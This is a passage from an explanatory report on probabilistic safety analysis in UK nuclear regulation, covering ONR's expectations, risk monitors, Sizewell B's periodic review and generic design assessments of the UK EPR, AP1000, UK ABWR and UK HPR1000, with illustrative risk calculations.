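A submission describes the plant's design and operating arrangements as of a freeze date, and all the models and data should match that date. If analysts combined the 2022 cooling system with the 2019 electrical system, the model would represent a configuration the plant never had.

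### Codes and data

A PSA depends on many computer programs. One might calculate how hot the fuel gets after a pipe break, another how the containment responds, and a third which combinations of failures damage the fuel. In AV.4, ONR asks dutyholders to develop, maintain and apply computer models and datasets under quality management procedures. Licence Condition 17 requires quality assurance for everything that affects safety, and ONR expects this to cover every phase of a PSA.

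Inspectors may ask for evidence that the owner has validated each program for this design and that trained people ran it within the range of conditions for which it is accurate. They may also ask for input files that an auditor can follow.

These checks matter because a wrong answer often looks reasonable. If an analyst typed 0.002 instead of 0.02 for the diesels, the calculated frequency of fuel damage after a loss of the grid would fall from 7 to 5 in 10 million a year. The lower figure would not look suspicious, so a second person has to compare the input with its source.

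### What a peer review does

ONR expects a PSA to have had an independent assessment or peer review with acceptable findings. It refers inspectors to the standards that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly. ONR has not reviewed these standards comprehensively, but it has accepted some of them as relevant good practice.

Under the ASME/ANS approach, experienced analysts who did not work on the model compare it with a long list of technical requirements, one part of the PSA at a time. They read the documentation, question the people who wrote it and trace selected results through the model. They record where the model falls short, and the owner has to resolve the findings. The IAEA sends teams of international specialists to do similar reviews at a country's request.

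The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on peer review more openly than ONR does. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a guide for trial use, endorses the relevant ASME/ANS standard, with some exceptions, along with the industry's guidance on peer review. One purpose is to reduce the need for NRC staff to review each analysis in depth, so that they can concentrate on key assumptions and areas of concern. ONR's inspectors use peer review findings to plan their own assessment.

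An American-style review is consistent because every owner's model is checked against the same list. But reviewers see the model only briefly, and they may share the analysts' habits because they come from the same profession. For example, when analysts everywhere left natural convection out of their models, a reviewer would have had little reason to object.

### How inspectors sample the model

In its checklist for power reactors, ONR tells inspectors to consider asking for the scope and findings of any peer review, and for the owner's plan to address the findings. They may also ask the owner to assess its own PSA against the checklist. ONR expects to receive all the model's computer files and to have a licence for the software, or some other way to run it. Its specialists can then change an assumption without waiting for the owner.

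Inspectors cannot check everything, and random checks would be a poor use of their time. If a model has 5,000 basic events and ten contain serious errors, an inspector who checks 250 at random will miss all ten about 60% of the time. It is better to check the events that matter most to the risk, but the ranking comes from the model under review. If the illustrative plant's analysts had entered 0.00001 instead of 0.001 for the common cause failure of the diesels, that failure's share of the total risk would fall from 14% to less than 1%, and it would drop down the ranking.

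The risk increase factor is a better guide here because it measures how much the risk would rise if the event were certain to happen. For the same mistake, it would rise from 136 to about 157, so an inspector who sorted the events by it would still find the common cause near the top. Neither measure helps with something the analysts left out, such as a shared battery. An electrical inspector has to start from the wiring diagrams to find that.

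### Living PSA

A PSA that was accurate when the plant opened gradually becomes inaccurate as the owner replaces equipment, the plant's own failure record grows, and researchers learn more about accidents. ONR therefore expects a living PSA, which the owner updates as necessary to reflect these changes.

ONR asks owners in AV.7 to collect data throughout a facility's life. For a power reactor, it expects a database of events that disrupted or could have disrupted normal operation, along with any resulting equipment failures and any maintenance under way at the time. The owner also needs to count successful tests, because six failures in 120 attempts imply a much higher failure rate than six in 1,000.

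Updating can change the result considerably. With six failures in 120 attempts, the estimate for each illustrative diesel rose from 0.02 to 0.036. If the analysts still assume that 5% of failures come from a common cause, that probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0018, and the frequency of fuel damage after a loss of the grid becomes:

0.05 × (0.036² + 0.0018) × 0.01 = 15 in 10 million a year

An owner who never updated the model would go on making decisions with a figure of 7.

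ONR does not set a fixed interval for these updates. American rules require operators with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to upgrade their PSA every four years. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events and operating modes in the standards that the NRC had endorsed a year earlier. Updates on a fixed schedule are harder to put off. ONR's approach lets an owner update sooner after a large change and do less when little has happened, but inspectors have to notice when an owner falls behind.

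The main backstop in Britain is the periodic safety review. Licence Condition 15 requires licensees to review and reassess their safety cases periodically, which they normally do every ten years. They compare the plant with current standards, check that the safety case still describes it, consider whether the equipment will remain adequate until the next review, and identify improvements. In its text on AV.8, ONR says that licensees should also carry out shorter interim reviews, depending on how many significant changes they have made.

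### Risk monitors

A risk monitor models the plant's current state, so it leaves out the averages used in an annual PSA, such as the allowance for a reactor being at power only 90% of the time. Staff can also enter conditions that make some faults more likely, such as debris that could block the seawater intake.

At the illustrative plant, the risk of fuel damage after a loss of the grid would vary widely:

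| Equipment out of service | Risk level (in 10 million a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| One diesel | 105 |
| Backup cooling | 700 |
| One diesel and the backup cooling | 10,500 |

Suppose each repair takes three days. Doing one after the other adds a total of about 6.5 in 10 million to the chance of an accident, nearly as much as a year of normal running. Doing both at once adds about 86 in 10 million, thirteen times as much. Engineers call avoiding such overlaps "smoothing risk peaks".

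The risk added by an outage depends on its duration as well as its peak. Thirty days with one diesel out of service adds about 8 in 10 million, while three days without the backup cooling adds less than 6 in 10 million, although its peak is nearly seven times higher. A planner who compared only the peaks would therefore choose the option that adds more risk.

Owners can use the same arithmetic to set time limits in a plant's technical specifications, the rules on what equipment must be available. If the owner of the example plant allowed each repair to add no more than 2 in 10 million to the risk, a diesel generator could be out of service for about a week, but the backup cooling for only a day.

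According to ONR, control room staff at Heysham 2, Torness and Sizewell B use risk monitors to manage the plant's current configuration, and planners use them to schedule maintenance well in advance. Staff also hear the current risk level in daily briefings.

A risk monitor has the same gaps as the PSA behind it. If the illustrative plant's analysts had left out the shared battery, planners could take the battery out of service and the monitor would still show a risk of 7 in 10 million a year. But with the battery out, any loss of the grid would damage the fuel, and this would happen about once in 20 years. Some components are not in the PSA, so staff have to choose a modelled component to represent them.

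Inspectors should therefore ask whether the model covers the reactor's current operating mode, and whether station procedures explain when staff may use the risk monitor and what they must do about a high reading. They should also ask how the owner chose the thresholds between risk levels, because thresholds set too high would make almost any plan look acceptable. ONR expects deterministic arguments to support the monitor's results. For example, a rule that some source of backup power must always be available would have kept the battery in service.

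### The danger of many small increases

Even an inspector who heeds ONR's warning against "salami-slicing" and adds up the separate increases may understate the total, because failures multiply. Suppose that the owner of the illustrative plant tests both the diesels and the backup cooling less often, and that this doubles every failure probability, including the common cause:

| Change | Fuel damage after loss of the grid (in 10 million a year) |
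|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Test the diesels less often | 18 |
| Test the backup cooling less often | 14 |
| Both | 36 |

The two changes appear to add 11 and 7, which would bring the total to 25, but the real total is 36. If the owner makes the diesel change first and does not update the model, the backup cooling change will seem to add 7 when it really adds 18.

A living PSA corrects this mistake but can hide the effect of plant modifications. Suppose that better data reduce the calculated risk from 7 to 3, while ten years of small modifications add 4. The total is still 7, so the owner may conclude that nothing has changed, although the modifications have more than doubled the risk. To separate the two effects, analysts need to calculate the risk of the unmodified plant with the new data. The owner could keep an earlier plant configuration in the model, such as the one from the last periodic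 review, and compare every proposal with it.

### The PSAs of the operating stations

Britain had nine operating reactors in January 2026, according to Nuclear News' *EDF fleet update has encouraging news for U.K. nuclear industry* (2026). Eight are advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), two each at Hartlepool, Heysham 1, Heysham 2 and Torness, and the ninth is the pressurised water reactor at Sizewell B. The four at Hartlepool and Heysham 1 were designed without PSA.

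Unlike Sizewell B, AGRs have no separate containment building, and analysts do not divide their PSAs into the usual three levels. Each route through an event tree ends in one of six dose bands, from below 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) to above 1,000 mSv. The analysts calculate the doses outside the PSA. The top five bands match those in Target 8, so an inspector can compare the results with that target directly.

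The results are harder to compare with the other targets. A full comparison with Target 7, the risk of death to an individual off the site, needs a Level 3 PSA for every facility on the site. ONR says that most owners of existing facilities make conservative estimates from bounding cases instead. Where there is no Level 3 PSA, ONR expects an equivalent calculation of the harm to people off the site.

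Staff at Heysham 2 and Torness can use the risk monitor at power and in a few start-up and shutdown states, but they cannot use it to plan most outage work because the AGR PSAs leave out shutdown. Staff at Sizewell B can use their risk monitor to plan outages. They also use the PSA itself to assess modifications and urgent problems, and to decide how long equipment may be out of service.

### What the latest review found at Sizewell B

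EDF, which operates all nine reactors, began Sizewell B's third periodic safety review in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024. EDF concluded that the station was safe to operate until at least 2035. It found 42 issues significant to nuclear safety and 295 lesser ones. It considered none of the 42 urgent enough to resolve before ONR's decision. EDF's internal assurance team had examined the submission, and its nuclear safety committee had supported it.

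ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) summarises fifteen specialist assessments. Twelve found the review adequate, including the one on PSA. The inspectors for fault studies, internal hazards and external hazards found it inadequate, mainly because EDF had not reviewed its deterministic and hazards analysis in enough depth. EDF argued that earlier reviews had considered the standards of their time, but the fault studies inspector saw too little evidence that EDF had considered modern standards.

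The PSA inspector was satisfied with most of EDF's review of the living PSA and considered its use in daily decisions good practice. The inspector also looked closely at two parts of the model that contribute significantly to the risk, fires and failures of pressurised parts such as pipes. Neither fully met ONR's expectations or international standards. ONR made five findings on the PSA:

- EDF should check that its reasons for leaving some hazards out of the model are still valid, and find a way to repeat this check periodically.
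- The fire PSA should represent the plant adequately and use up-to-date methods and data.
- The PSA for pressurised parts should do the same.
- EDF should update the Level 2 PSA, on which it had made little progress since the previous review.
- EDF should update the Level 3 PSA, including its data on population, weather and food production.

These findings show how a living PSA can become out of date even when its owner uses it daily. Staff will notice if the model omits a new pump, because the pump will be missing from the risk monitor, but daily use does not alert them to better methods for analysing fires or to population growth downwind. Planners can probably rely on the monitor when they compare repairs that mainly affect ordinary equipment faults, but they should be more cautious about equipment that protects the plant from fire, where the model is weaker.

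The review process had also missed anomalies in the external hazards case that came to light later, and ONR asked EDF to consider why. Some safety-significant issues from the second review were still open, although ONR had made its decision on that review in January 2015 and normally expects owners to finish improvements within two years of the decision. The foreword to ONR's *The United Kingdom's Sixth National Report* (2013) had credited periodic reviews with many years of monitoring and improving safety. The record at Sizewell B is more mixed, since a weakness identified in a review can remain uncorrected for ten years.

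ONR found no immediate safety concern that would require the station to shut down, but it concluded that EDF's arrangements under Licence Condition 15 were inadequate. It sent an enforcement letter and told the company to resubmit its reviews of the deterministic and hazards analysis. ONR says it cannot judge whether the station is suitable to run to 2035 until EDF does so. It also recommended inspecting, by January 2028, how quickly EDF is dealing with the shortfalls.

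EDF had relied on one in-depth review of Sizewell B's safety case every ten years, whereas at the AGRs it also carried out interim reviews. ONR suggested that EDF consider reviewing hazards more often. EDF hopes to run the station until 2055, and the hazards may change considerably by then. ONR found that EDF had considered climate change only to a limited extent, and asked it to reassess coastal flooding, heavy rain and high air temperatures.

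## 2007–2017: findings on the UK EPR, AP1000 and UK ABWR

Sizewell B had been running for thirty years when ONR's inspectors reported that its fire analysis fell short. Inspectors can ask for changes to a new design before construction starts, and generic design assessment (GDA) began in 2007 for that purpose. Three designs had completed it by the end of 2017. The French companies EDF and AREVA submitted the UK EPR, and the American company Westinghouse submitted the AP1000. Both are pressurised water reactors, like Sizewell B. The third, Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, is a boiling water reactor, in which steam from the reactor vessel drives the turbine directly.

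### How a design assessment ends

For the UK EPR and the AP1000, inspectors examined the vendor's claims in Step 2, the arguments behind them in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. For a PSA, the evidence was the detailed models and data. Inspectors sampled the documents and wrote to the vendor when something was missing or unclear. They raised most questions as technical queries, more serious gaps as regulatory observations and the most serious as regulatory issues.

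Inspectors record some of the gaps that remain at the end of Step 4 as GDA issues, which the vendor must close before ONR gives its final acceptance of the design, the design acceptance confirmation. ONR can give interim acceptance if it finds the vendor's plan for resolving the issues credible. ONR (2011) accepted EDF and AREVA's plans for the UK EPR on these terms. Safety-related construction of the nuclear island (the reactor and the buildings close around it) could not start until the companies had closed the issues.

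An assessment finding is a gap that can wait. It passes to whichever company later holds the site licence, with a milestone by which that company should deal with it. These are some of the findings on the UK EPR's PSA:

| Milestone | What the licensee must have done by then |
|---|---|
| First safety-related concrete for the nuclear island | Brought the main PSA report into line with the computer model |
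| Delivery of mechanical and electrical safety equipment | Added ventilation and other support systems to the model |
| Arrival of fuel on the site | Added fires and floods during shutdown |
| Loading of fuel into the reactor | Removed the artificial asymmetries from the model |

ONR and the vendor also agreed to leave some matters out of the assessment, such as how often operators would test key components. Many of these later became findings. The choice between an issue and a finding therefore largely determined who had to fill the gap and when.

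### The UK EPR's results

EDF and AREVA submitted a PSA at all three levels. According to ONR's *Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment* (2011), it covered every operating state from full power to refuelling, and it included the reactor core, spent fuel pool, fuel handling and waste tanks. The model had 168 event trees for Level 1 and 128 for Level 2. The analysts linked them in one program, so that failures early in an accident were carried through to the containment analysis. ONR considered this linking one of the PSA's main strengths.

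EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* gives a total core damage frequency, excluding earthquakes, of 7.1 in 10 million a year, or about once in 1.4 million years. Equipment failures, pipe breaks and other internal events account for 5.3 of the 7.1, hazards inside the plant for 1.0 and external hazards for 0.8. ONR has no target for core damage, so EDF and AREVA set their own targets, which the results met.

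For harm to people, EDF Energy says that the designers adopted the UK's basic safety objectives (BSOs) as their own design objectives. In ONR's summary, the results meet all of them:

| Target | BSO (in a million a year) | UK EPR (in a million a year) | Times below the BSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: risk of death to a person off the site | 1 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 8: dose of 0.1–1 millisieverts (mSv) | 10,000 | 1,400 | 7 |
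| 8: 1–10 mSv | 1,000 | 13 | 77 |
| 8: 10–100 mSv | 100 | 1.2 | 83 |
| 8: 100–1,000 mSv | 10 | 0.15 | 67 |
| 8: over 1,000 mSv | 1 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 9: accidents that kill 100 or more people | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.25 |

The analysts derived the Target 7 figure from the Target 8 results. They multiplied the highest dose in each band by a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert and by the band's frequency. If they counted death as certain above 1,000 mSv, the five contributions, in deaths per million years, are:

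0.07 + 0.0065 + 0.006 + 0.0075 + 0.08 = 0.17

Over 40% of the risk comes from the lowest band, small releases that would happen about once in 700 years. An analysis of core damage alone would miss most of that risk. The total is cautious in assuming that the wind always blows towards the person. It leaves out early deaths from radiation sickness, but counting every dose above 1,000 mSv as fatal would cover these.

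The margin for Target 9 is much smaller, with the result only 20% below the BSO. To decide which releases could kill 100 people, the analysts used a 1982 study of the consequences of accidents at Sizewell. The Health Protection Agency's independent calculations for ONR broadly confirmed their results but suggested that some of the releases could kill far more than 100. Target 9 also applies to a whole site, and Hinkley Point C will have two of these reactors. If each had the generic frequency, the site's total would be 0.16 in a million a year, above the BSO of 0.1 but far below the basic safety level (BSL) of 10.

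### Accidents missing from the UK EPR's model

The 2011 reviews included what inspectors called a risk gap analysis, a set of rough calculations of how much each shortfall might add to the risk. Its main purpose was to show which findings mattered most. ONR warned that the analysis was unsuitable for producing credible alternative results.

EDF and AREVA had omitted fires and floods during shutdown from the model. They argued that staff working on the equipment would notice a fire quickly and have longer to respond. ONR replied that the same work could start more fires, and that more safety equipment would be out of service. Data from the American version of the EPR suggested that the omitted risk was small. ONR still wanted the analysis, because operators would need it to write their shutdown procedures.

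For earthquakes, EDF and AREVA used a seismic margins assessment, in which engineers estimate how strong an earthquake the plant would survive. They calculate the ground acceleration at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 5%. The companies aimed for 0.4 g, 1.6 times the design basis earthquake, and found that the plant could withstand more than 0.6 g.

A seismic margin is not a frequency, so it cannot be added to the total. In the gap analysis, inspectors combined the strength of the electrical switchgear, which limited the plant's strength, with a typical British estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. They concluded that earthquakes might contribute about as much to core damage as the other main causes, but thought this was probably too high. If earthquakes added even 2 in 10 million a year to the core damage frequency, and the same share of these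 accidents as of other accidents led to a large release, the Target 9 figure would rise from 0.80 to about 1.03 in 10 million a year, just above the BSO. ONR asked the future licensee for a full seismic PSA.

The model also left out ventilation failures, because the designers had not yet worked out the details. EDF and AREVA estimated from the French EPR that including them would raise the core damage frequency by up to 6%. Ventilation had more weight in the American study, partly because its analysts assumed hotter weather.

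EDF and AREVA modelled most accident sequences for 24 hours. Their sensitivity study of longer accidents covered a 192-hour loss of the grid and a 100-hour loss of cooling water. ONR took some reassurance from the results but called them "certainly not negligible". The results also showed that operators would need to plan for measures such as repairing diesel generators and feeding the steam generators from the fire-fighting supply.

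EDF and AREVA closed two other gaps in scope during the assessment, after regulatory observations. They added the complete break of a main cooling pipe to the model and moved maintenance from a separate sensitivity study into the main results.

### How well the model matched the plant

The analysts modelled every pipe break in the same cooling loop. This hardly changes the total risk but distorts the calculated importance of individual pumps. ONR accepted this simplification for GDA but required a symmetric model before the operator loads fuel.

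The UK EPR's probabilistic safety analysis took many of its success criteria, which define the minimum equipment needed to keep the fuel cool, from calculations for the Finnish EPR at Olkiluoto. Those calculations assumed a thermal power of 4,300 megawatts, while the UK EPR would produce 4,500. The higher power made little difference in the case inspectors tested, but they warned that it could matter more across all the faults.

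The fire analysts treated each building as one zone and assumed that a fire would destroy all the vulnerable equipment in it. They also included the sprinklers' reliability in the fire frequency, which could hide a failure shared by the sprinklers and the safety systems. After a regulatory observation, EDF and AREVA recalculated two fires. For the turbine building, they modelled the fire-fighting supply explicitly. For a reactor cooling loop, they assumed that operators failed to start the sprinklers but took credit for trays that collect leaking oil. Neither change raised the core damage frequency.

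ONR's strongest intervention on the UK EPR concerned the computers that control the safety systems. A regulatory issue about their design led EDF and AREVA to add a non-computerised backup safety system. They rebuilt the PSA around it, assuming that it fails once in 1,000 demands. In the original model, the companies had represented instruments and computers with a few blocks, some of them undefined, and had not justified the failure probabilities. They later supplied most of the missing evidence. In a further sensitivity study, they added a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 wherever the protection system relied on a single measurement, such as one pressure reading, and the results still met the BSOs for the largest releases.

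### Borrowed data and separate samples

Much of the component data came from EDF's own French reactors, which ONR welcomed. But EDF calculated the probability of failure by dividing the number of failures by the number of times the component had to work. ONR expects the model to contain the failure rate and the time between tests, so that the owner can use it to compare monthly tests with quarterly ones.

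The common cause failure figures came from a 1995 European utilities' document, which later editions had replaced, and the analysts applied the same figures to every type of component. They also assumed, with one exception, that similar components in different systems fail independently. Inspectors judged the figures cautious enough to estimate the total risk, but not precise enough to show which components most needed protection.

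In some accidents, safety valves have to open and close many times, but the data covered only one attempt. EDF and AREVA replied that newer experience showed the data to be up to 100 times too pessimistic. ONR found this encouraging but still asked the licensee to model the repeated opening and closing with realistic data, rather than simply let the two errors cancel out.

In the uncertainty analysis, the software sampled a separate value for each component even when several shared the same failure rate. This makes the mean too low, as the example of the two identical diesels showed. EDF and AREVA chose this method because they thought that treating all such components as perfectly linked would be misleading. When they repeated the calculation with linked values, the core damage frequency hardly changed. ONR was less certain about one accident, a leak from the reactor's high-pressure circuit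 into low-pressure pipes that lead outside the containment. Raising its frequency tenfold, the most that linking the values could raise it, had a moderate effect on large releases.

### Documents that did not match the model

The inspectors had most trouble with the documentation. EDF and AREVA had kept improving the model without updating the report that described it, and their log was not detailed enough to connect the two. One document gave operators 60 minutes to start a cooling pump by hand, and another gave them 120. The difference changed the probability of an error by only about 25%, but nobody could write a procedure from conflicting times. For accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down, the document the companies cited contained none of the necessary calculations, which inspectors eventually found through a further reference.

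ONR issued a regulatory observation, and the companies responded with a list of current documents, a fuller log giving the reason for each change, and a procedure for updating the model. Separately, the assumptions behind the PSA were still scattered across its reports, so ONR told the licensee to gather them in one place before pouring the first safety-related concrete.

Inspectors also checked the software after the Finnish regulator reported errors in another EPR model. They found one affected release category, which the program could underestimate by about 20%. That category contributed less than 0.5% of large releases, and EDF and AREVA corrected the error.

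ONR concluded that the PSA was adequate for this stage and raised no GDA issue on it, though it recorded more than forty findings. The UK EPR received final acceptance in December 2012.

### What the PSA changed in the UK EPR

EDF and AREVA credited the PSA with several improvements to the design:

- two additional diesel generators for a total loss of power
- different types of sensor and actuator for shutting down the reactor
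- stronger isolation of the pipes that pass through the containment
- an additional main feedwater pump
- chilled water to cool the low-pressure injection pumps
- better automatic starting of emergency cooling when the water level is low during shutdown
- two more lines for releasing steam and water, so that operators can cool the core by adding water and letting it escape

The designers had made these changes before ONR saw the final PSA, so the model represents the improved plant, not the weaknesses that prompted the changes. The list comes from the vendor, which is a reason for some caution, but ONR accepted it as clear evidence that the PSA had influenced the design. Most of the changes address accidents caused by successive failures, such as losing the grid and then every diesel generator.

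### The AP1000: two issues open until 2017

The AP1000 relies heavily on passive cooling. Westinghouse submitted a Level 1 and Level 2 PSA, a simplified Level 3 and a separate analysis of the spent fuel pool. The main PSA covered internal faults and hazards, including those during low power and shutdown.

In Step 2, the regulator had found both vendors' techniques consistent with the SAPs, according to HSE's *EDF/AREVA EPR Step 2 PSA Assessment* and *Westinghouse AP 1000 Step 2 PSA Assessment*. The difference appeared only when inspectors looked at the details. In ONR's *Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment of the Westinghouse AP1000® Reactor* (2011), the inspector concluded that the PSA needed "substantial improvements" and did not allow a complete and reliable comparison with the numerical targets.

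Two shortfalls, in the success criteria and the fire PSA, made the risk uncertain enough that they became GDA issues. To illustrate why success criteria matter, suppose four valves have to release pressure so that water can flow into the reactor by gravity, and each fails independently once in 100 demands.

| Valves that have to open | How the system fails | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 4 | At least 3 stay shut | 4 in a million |
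| Any 3 of 4 | At least 2 stay shut | 590 in a million |

If the supporting calculation is wrong about a single valve, the failure probability is about 150 times too low, no matter how good the valve data are. Fixing the criteria also meant considering initiating faults that Westinghouse had left out.

ONR reached an overall view before these corrections were made. Its gap analysis suggested that the frequencies of core damage and large releases were higher than Westinghouse had estimated, but lower than those of operating pressurised water reactors. The inspector therefore thought the design could meet the BSOs for Targets 7 and 9, depending on closure of the two issues, the effect of issues in other subjects, and the final design and site. The analysis also suggested that the main sources of risk might change, which could alter which improvements were reasonably practicable. ONR judged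 the AP1000 suitable for construction in Britain, subject to these conditions.

This judgement is harder to defend than the one on the UK EPR. ONR had described the gap analysis for the UK EPR as unsuitable for producing alternative results, yet it relied on a similar analysis to argue that the AP1000's risk was probably low. The argument is reasonable if ONR meant only that the gaps would not make the design worse than existing reactors. The restriction on construction also meant that a mistake would not have put anyone at risk.

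Westinghouse paused the process in 2011 with 51 issues open across all subjects and, according to ONR, returned in 2014 to close them. ONR assessed the fire PSA in a separate report. The Environment Agency assesses designs jointly with ONR, and its *GDA supplement to the decision document for the AP1000® reactor design* (2017) records that it was satisfied with how the issues within its remit were resolved. ONR gave its final acceptance in March 2017, which its rules allowed only once Westinghouse had closed both PSA issues.

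Some PSA work remained after ONR closed the issues. When ONR closed a related issue on faults during shutdown, it noted that the future licensee had yet to provide a modern, full-scope shutdown PSA. The licensee would then have to check that the frequencies assumed in the design basis analysis matched those in the new PSA, and change the safety case if they did not.

### The UK ABWR: escalation during the assessment

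Hitachi-GE began the process in 2013 with a much less complete analysis. Nuclear Engineering International reported ONR's concern that Hitachi-GE's upper estimate of core damage frequency could lead to risk figures that would not meet ONR's expectations for new reactors. Hitachi-GE said the estimate was conservative. ONR replied that the analysis was simplified and seemed incomplete, and that it could not understand the risk without a full PSA.

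The vendor's defence was weak because nobody could tell whether the caution in some parts of the model outweighed the omissions in others. Both the caution and the omissions also distort the ranking of risks, as discussed earlier.

In July 2015 ONR raised a regulatory issue on the PSA for the UK ABWR, the second issue in two months according to World Nuclear News' *Second regulatory issue raised with UK ABWR*. Inspectors wanted Hitachi-GE to produce a "suitable and sufficient" PSA, the wording used in FA.10. According to ONR's *UK ABWR Regulatory Issue and Resolution Plan issued*, the company had to satisfy them on this before they would consider accepting the design. ONR judged the company's resolution plan credible and later assessed what it delivered in *Assessment of the response to RI-ABWR-0002*.

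Hitachi-GE responded with new analysis. *Development and Application of Level 3 PSA for the UK ABWR* (Ang, Niculae and colleagues, 2018) describes a full-scope PSA whose Level 3 part was meant to show that a single reactor met the UK targets and to support the ALARP argument. *Insights from Internal Fire PSA of UK ABWR in Generic Design Phase* (Ishiwatari, Shiota and Guymer, 2018) reports a fire model covering Levels 1 and 2 at full power, but only a rough Level 1 analysis for selected shutdown states and the spent fuel pool. Reviewers checked the fire PSA against the American ASME/ANS standard. People who worked on the analysis co-wrote both papers, so the papers are better evidence of its scope than of its quality. ONR (2017) published its final PSA assessment in December 2017 and accepted the design that month.

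### The recurring gaps and why ONR accepted some of them

Fire and shutdown analysis caused problems in all three designs. The UK EPR's model had no fires during shutdown, the AP1000's fire PSA became a GDA issue and its modern shutdown PSA was left to the licensee, and Hitachi-GE analysed shutdown fires in much less detail than fires at power. Both analyses depend on information that designers settle late. A fire analyst needs to know which cables run through which rooms, and a shutdown analyst needs to know which equipment the operator will take apart and when. The success criteria of the UK EPR and the AP1000 also fell short, because each criterion needs a calculation for that particular plant and analysts save a great deal of work by reusing old ones.

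ONR temporarily accepted a gap when the missing information did not yet exist, when a rough calculation suggested a small effect, or when the analysts had clearly made cautious assumptions. The UK EPR's fire analysis met the last two conditions, since the analysts assumed that each fire destroyed everything vulnerable in a building. This probably explains why ONR raised findings on it but an issue on the AP1000's fire analysis.

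The milestones may come too late for the PSA to affect the design. The licensee of a UK EPR need not finish the PSA for shutdown fires until fuel arrives on the site. By then the walls and cables are in place, so the results can change procedures but hardly the layout. ONR says that licensees must start work well before each milestone, and that FA.10 requires enough PSA to inform the design as it develops. Inspectors then have to notice if a licensee starts too late.

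The findings also need a licensee to resolve them. Britain has no AP1000 or UK ABWR, so no licensee has had to complete those analyses. The UK EPR's findings passed to NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C. ONR's *NNB GenCo* (2014) assesses the PSA in that company's own safety report.

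## 2017–2026: findings on the UK HPR1000 and small modular reactors

In January 2017 the government asked the regulators to assess a fourth design, the UK HPR1000, which ONR describes as proposed for Bradwell in Essex. It is a 1,180-megawatt pressurised water reactor that China General Nuclear (CGN) developed from plants it had built and run in China since the 1980s. The applicants, who included CGN and EDF, applied through a joint company. The reference plant, Fangchenggang 3 in China, was still under construction during the assessment. According to the UK HPR1000 website, ONR gave the design its final acceptance on 7 February 2022.

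ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Probabilistic Safety Analysis for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) concluded that the PSA "broadly meets" the expectations in TAG-030 and has "a credible and defensible basis". It recorded only two assessment findings, against more than forty for the UK EPR. The two counts are not really comparable, because the inspector classed many gaps in the UK HPR1000 PSA as minor shortfalls or left them for a future licensee to fill as "normal business". Similar gaps in the UK EPR PSA, such as reports that did not match the model, became findings with deadlines.

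### How the inspector worked

The vendor submitted a PSA at all three levels, covering every operating state. An outside contractor reviewed one set of samples from the PSA in depth, and the inspector reviewed another. Both compared the work with TAG-030 and international standards. The contractor also drafted questions for the vendor and estimated how much the gaps might add to the risk. The inspector dropped some of the contractor's points that mattered little to the risk.

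The inspector independently recalculated a sample of results, including human error and common cause failure probabilities, and reproduced all of them. Other specialists checked the engineering behind the model. The inspector raised and closed seven regulatory observations on the PSA, on subjects such as fires, computer reliability and the source of the data.

The vendor kept changing the design during the assessment, so most of the models that the inspector examined in detail describe earlier versions. A separate report estimated the effect of the later changes. The vendor submitted a new Level 1 model of the final design while the inspector was writing up the assessment, which left time for only a high-level check. ONR therefore accepted the final design largely on the basis of the detailed analysis of an earlier version and the estimated effect of the later changes.

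### The results

The vendor calculated that equipment failures and other internal events would damage the core 3.85 times in 10 million years, and fires 3.47 times. Flooding, weather, earthquakes and other hazards add about 0.5. The total of nearly 8 is approximate, because the parts are for different versions of the design. It is close to the UK EPR's 7.1, which excludes earthquakes.

Level 3 gave these results for harm to people off the site:

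| Target | Basic safety objective (BSO), in a million a year | UK HPR1000, in a million a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: risk of death to a person off the site | 1 | 0.11 | 9 times below |
| 8: dose of 0.1–1 millisieverts (mSv) | 10,000 | 23 | 440 times below |
| 8: 1–10 mSv | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| 8: 10–100 mSv | 100 | 0.27 | 370 times below |
| 8: 100–1,000 mSv | 10 | 0.19 | 52 times below |
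| 8: over 1,000 mSv | 1 | 0.08 | 12 times below |
| 9: accidents that kill 100 or more people | 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.3 times above |

The zero probably means that none of the representative releases gave a dose in that band, since accidents of that size are clearly possible.

The results for workers are less favourable against Target 6, which applies to single accidents. The vendor estimated that a control rod ejection would happen once in 10,000 years and give a worker 275 mSv. That frequency is ten times the objective for a dose of that size. The frequency of a dropped fuel assembly is more than five times the objective. Both frequencies are at least ten times below the basic safety level (BSL).

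The vendor also estimated a mean core damage frequency from internal events of 4.4 in 10 million a year, with a 5th percentile of 1.8 and a 95th percentile of 9.8. The inspector took this fairly narrow range as a sign of a "high level of accuracy". That conclusion is too strong, because the range reflects only uncertainty in the input values, and the model had a known gap in its treatment of computers.

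### Target 9: above the objective

The inspector described the result for Target 9 as "slightly above" the BSO and "well below" the BSL. The result is more than twice the BSO and about one-fortieth of the BSL, so inspectors could still ask for improvements.

The final design may do better, because the vendor changed it after building most of the models. If the Target 9 figure fell in the same proportion as the core damage frequency from internal events, it would be about 0.12 in a million, still just above the objective.

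Most of the Target 9 figure of 0.23 in a million a year seems to come from accidents that would harm many people but give the nearest person no more than 1,000 mSv. Accidents above that dose have a frequency of 0.08 in a million a year, so they can account for at most about a third of the figure. A designer who concentrated on the top band of Target 8 would overlook the lower-dose accidents.

The inspector expected further modifications to be grossly disproportionate unless they were easy to make, and found no major part of the design that needed more ALARP analysis. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that a modification brought the frequency down from 0.234 to the objective of 0.1 in a million a year, that the plant runs for its planned 60 years, and that the accident would cost £50 billion, an invented figure:

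0.134 in a million a year × 60 years × £50 billion = about £400,000

Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would have to spend no more than £4 million, which would pay for little redesign of a reactor. The calculation relies on the frequency estimated in the PSA. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the owner might have to spend around £70 million.

### The fans

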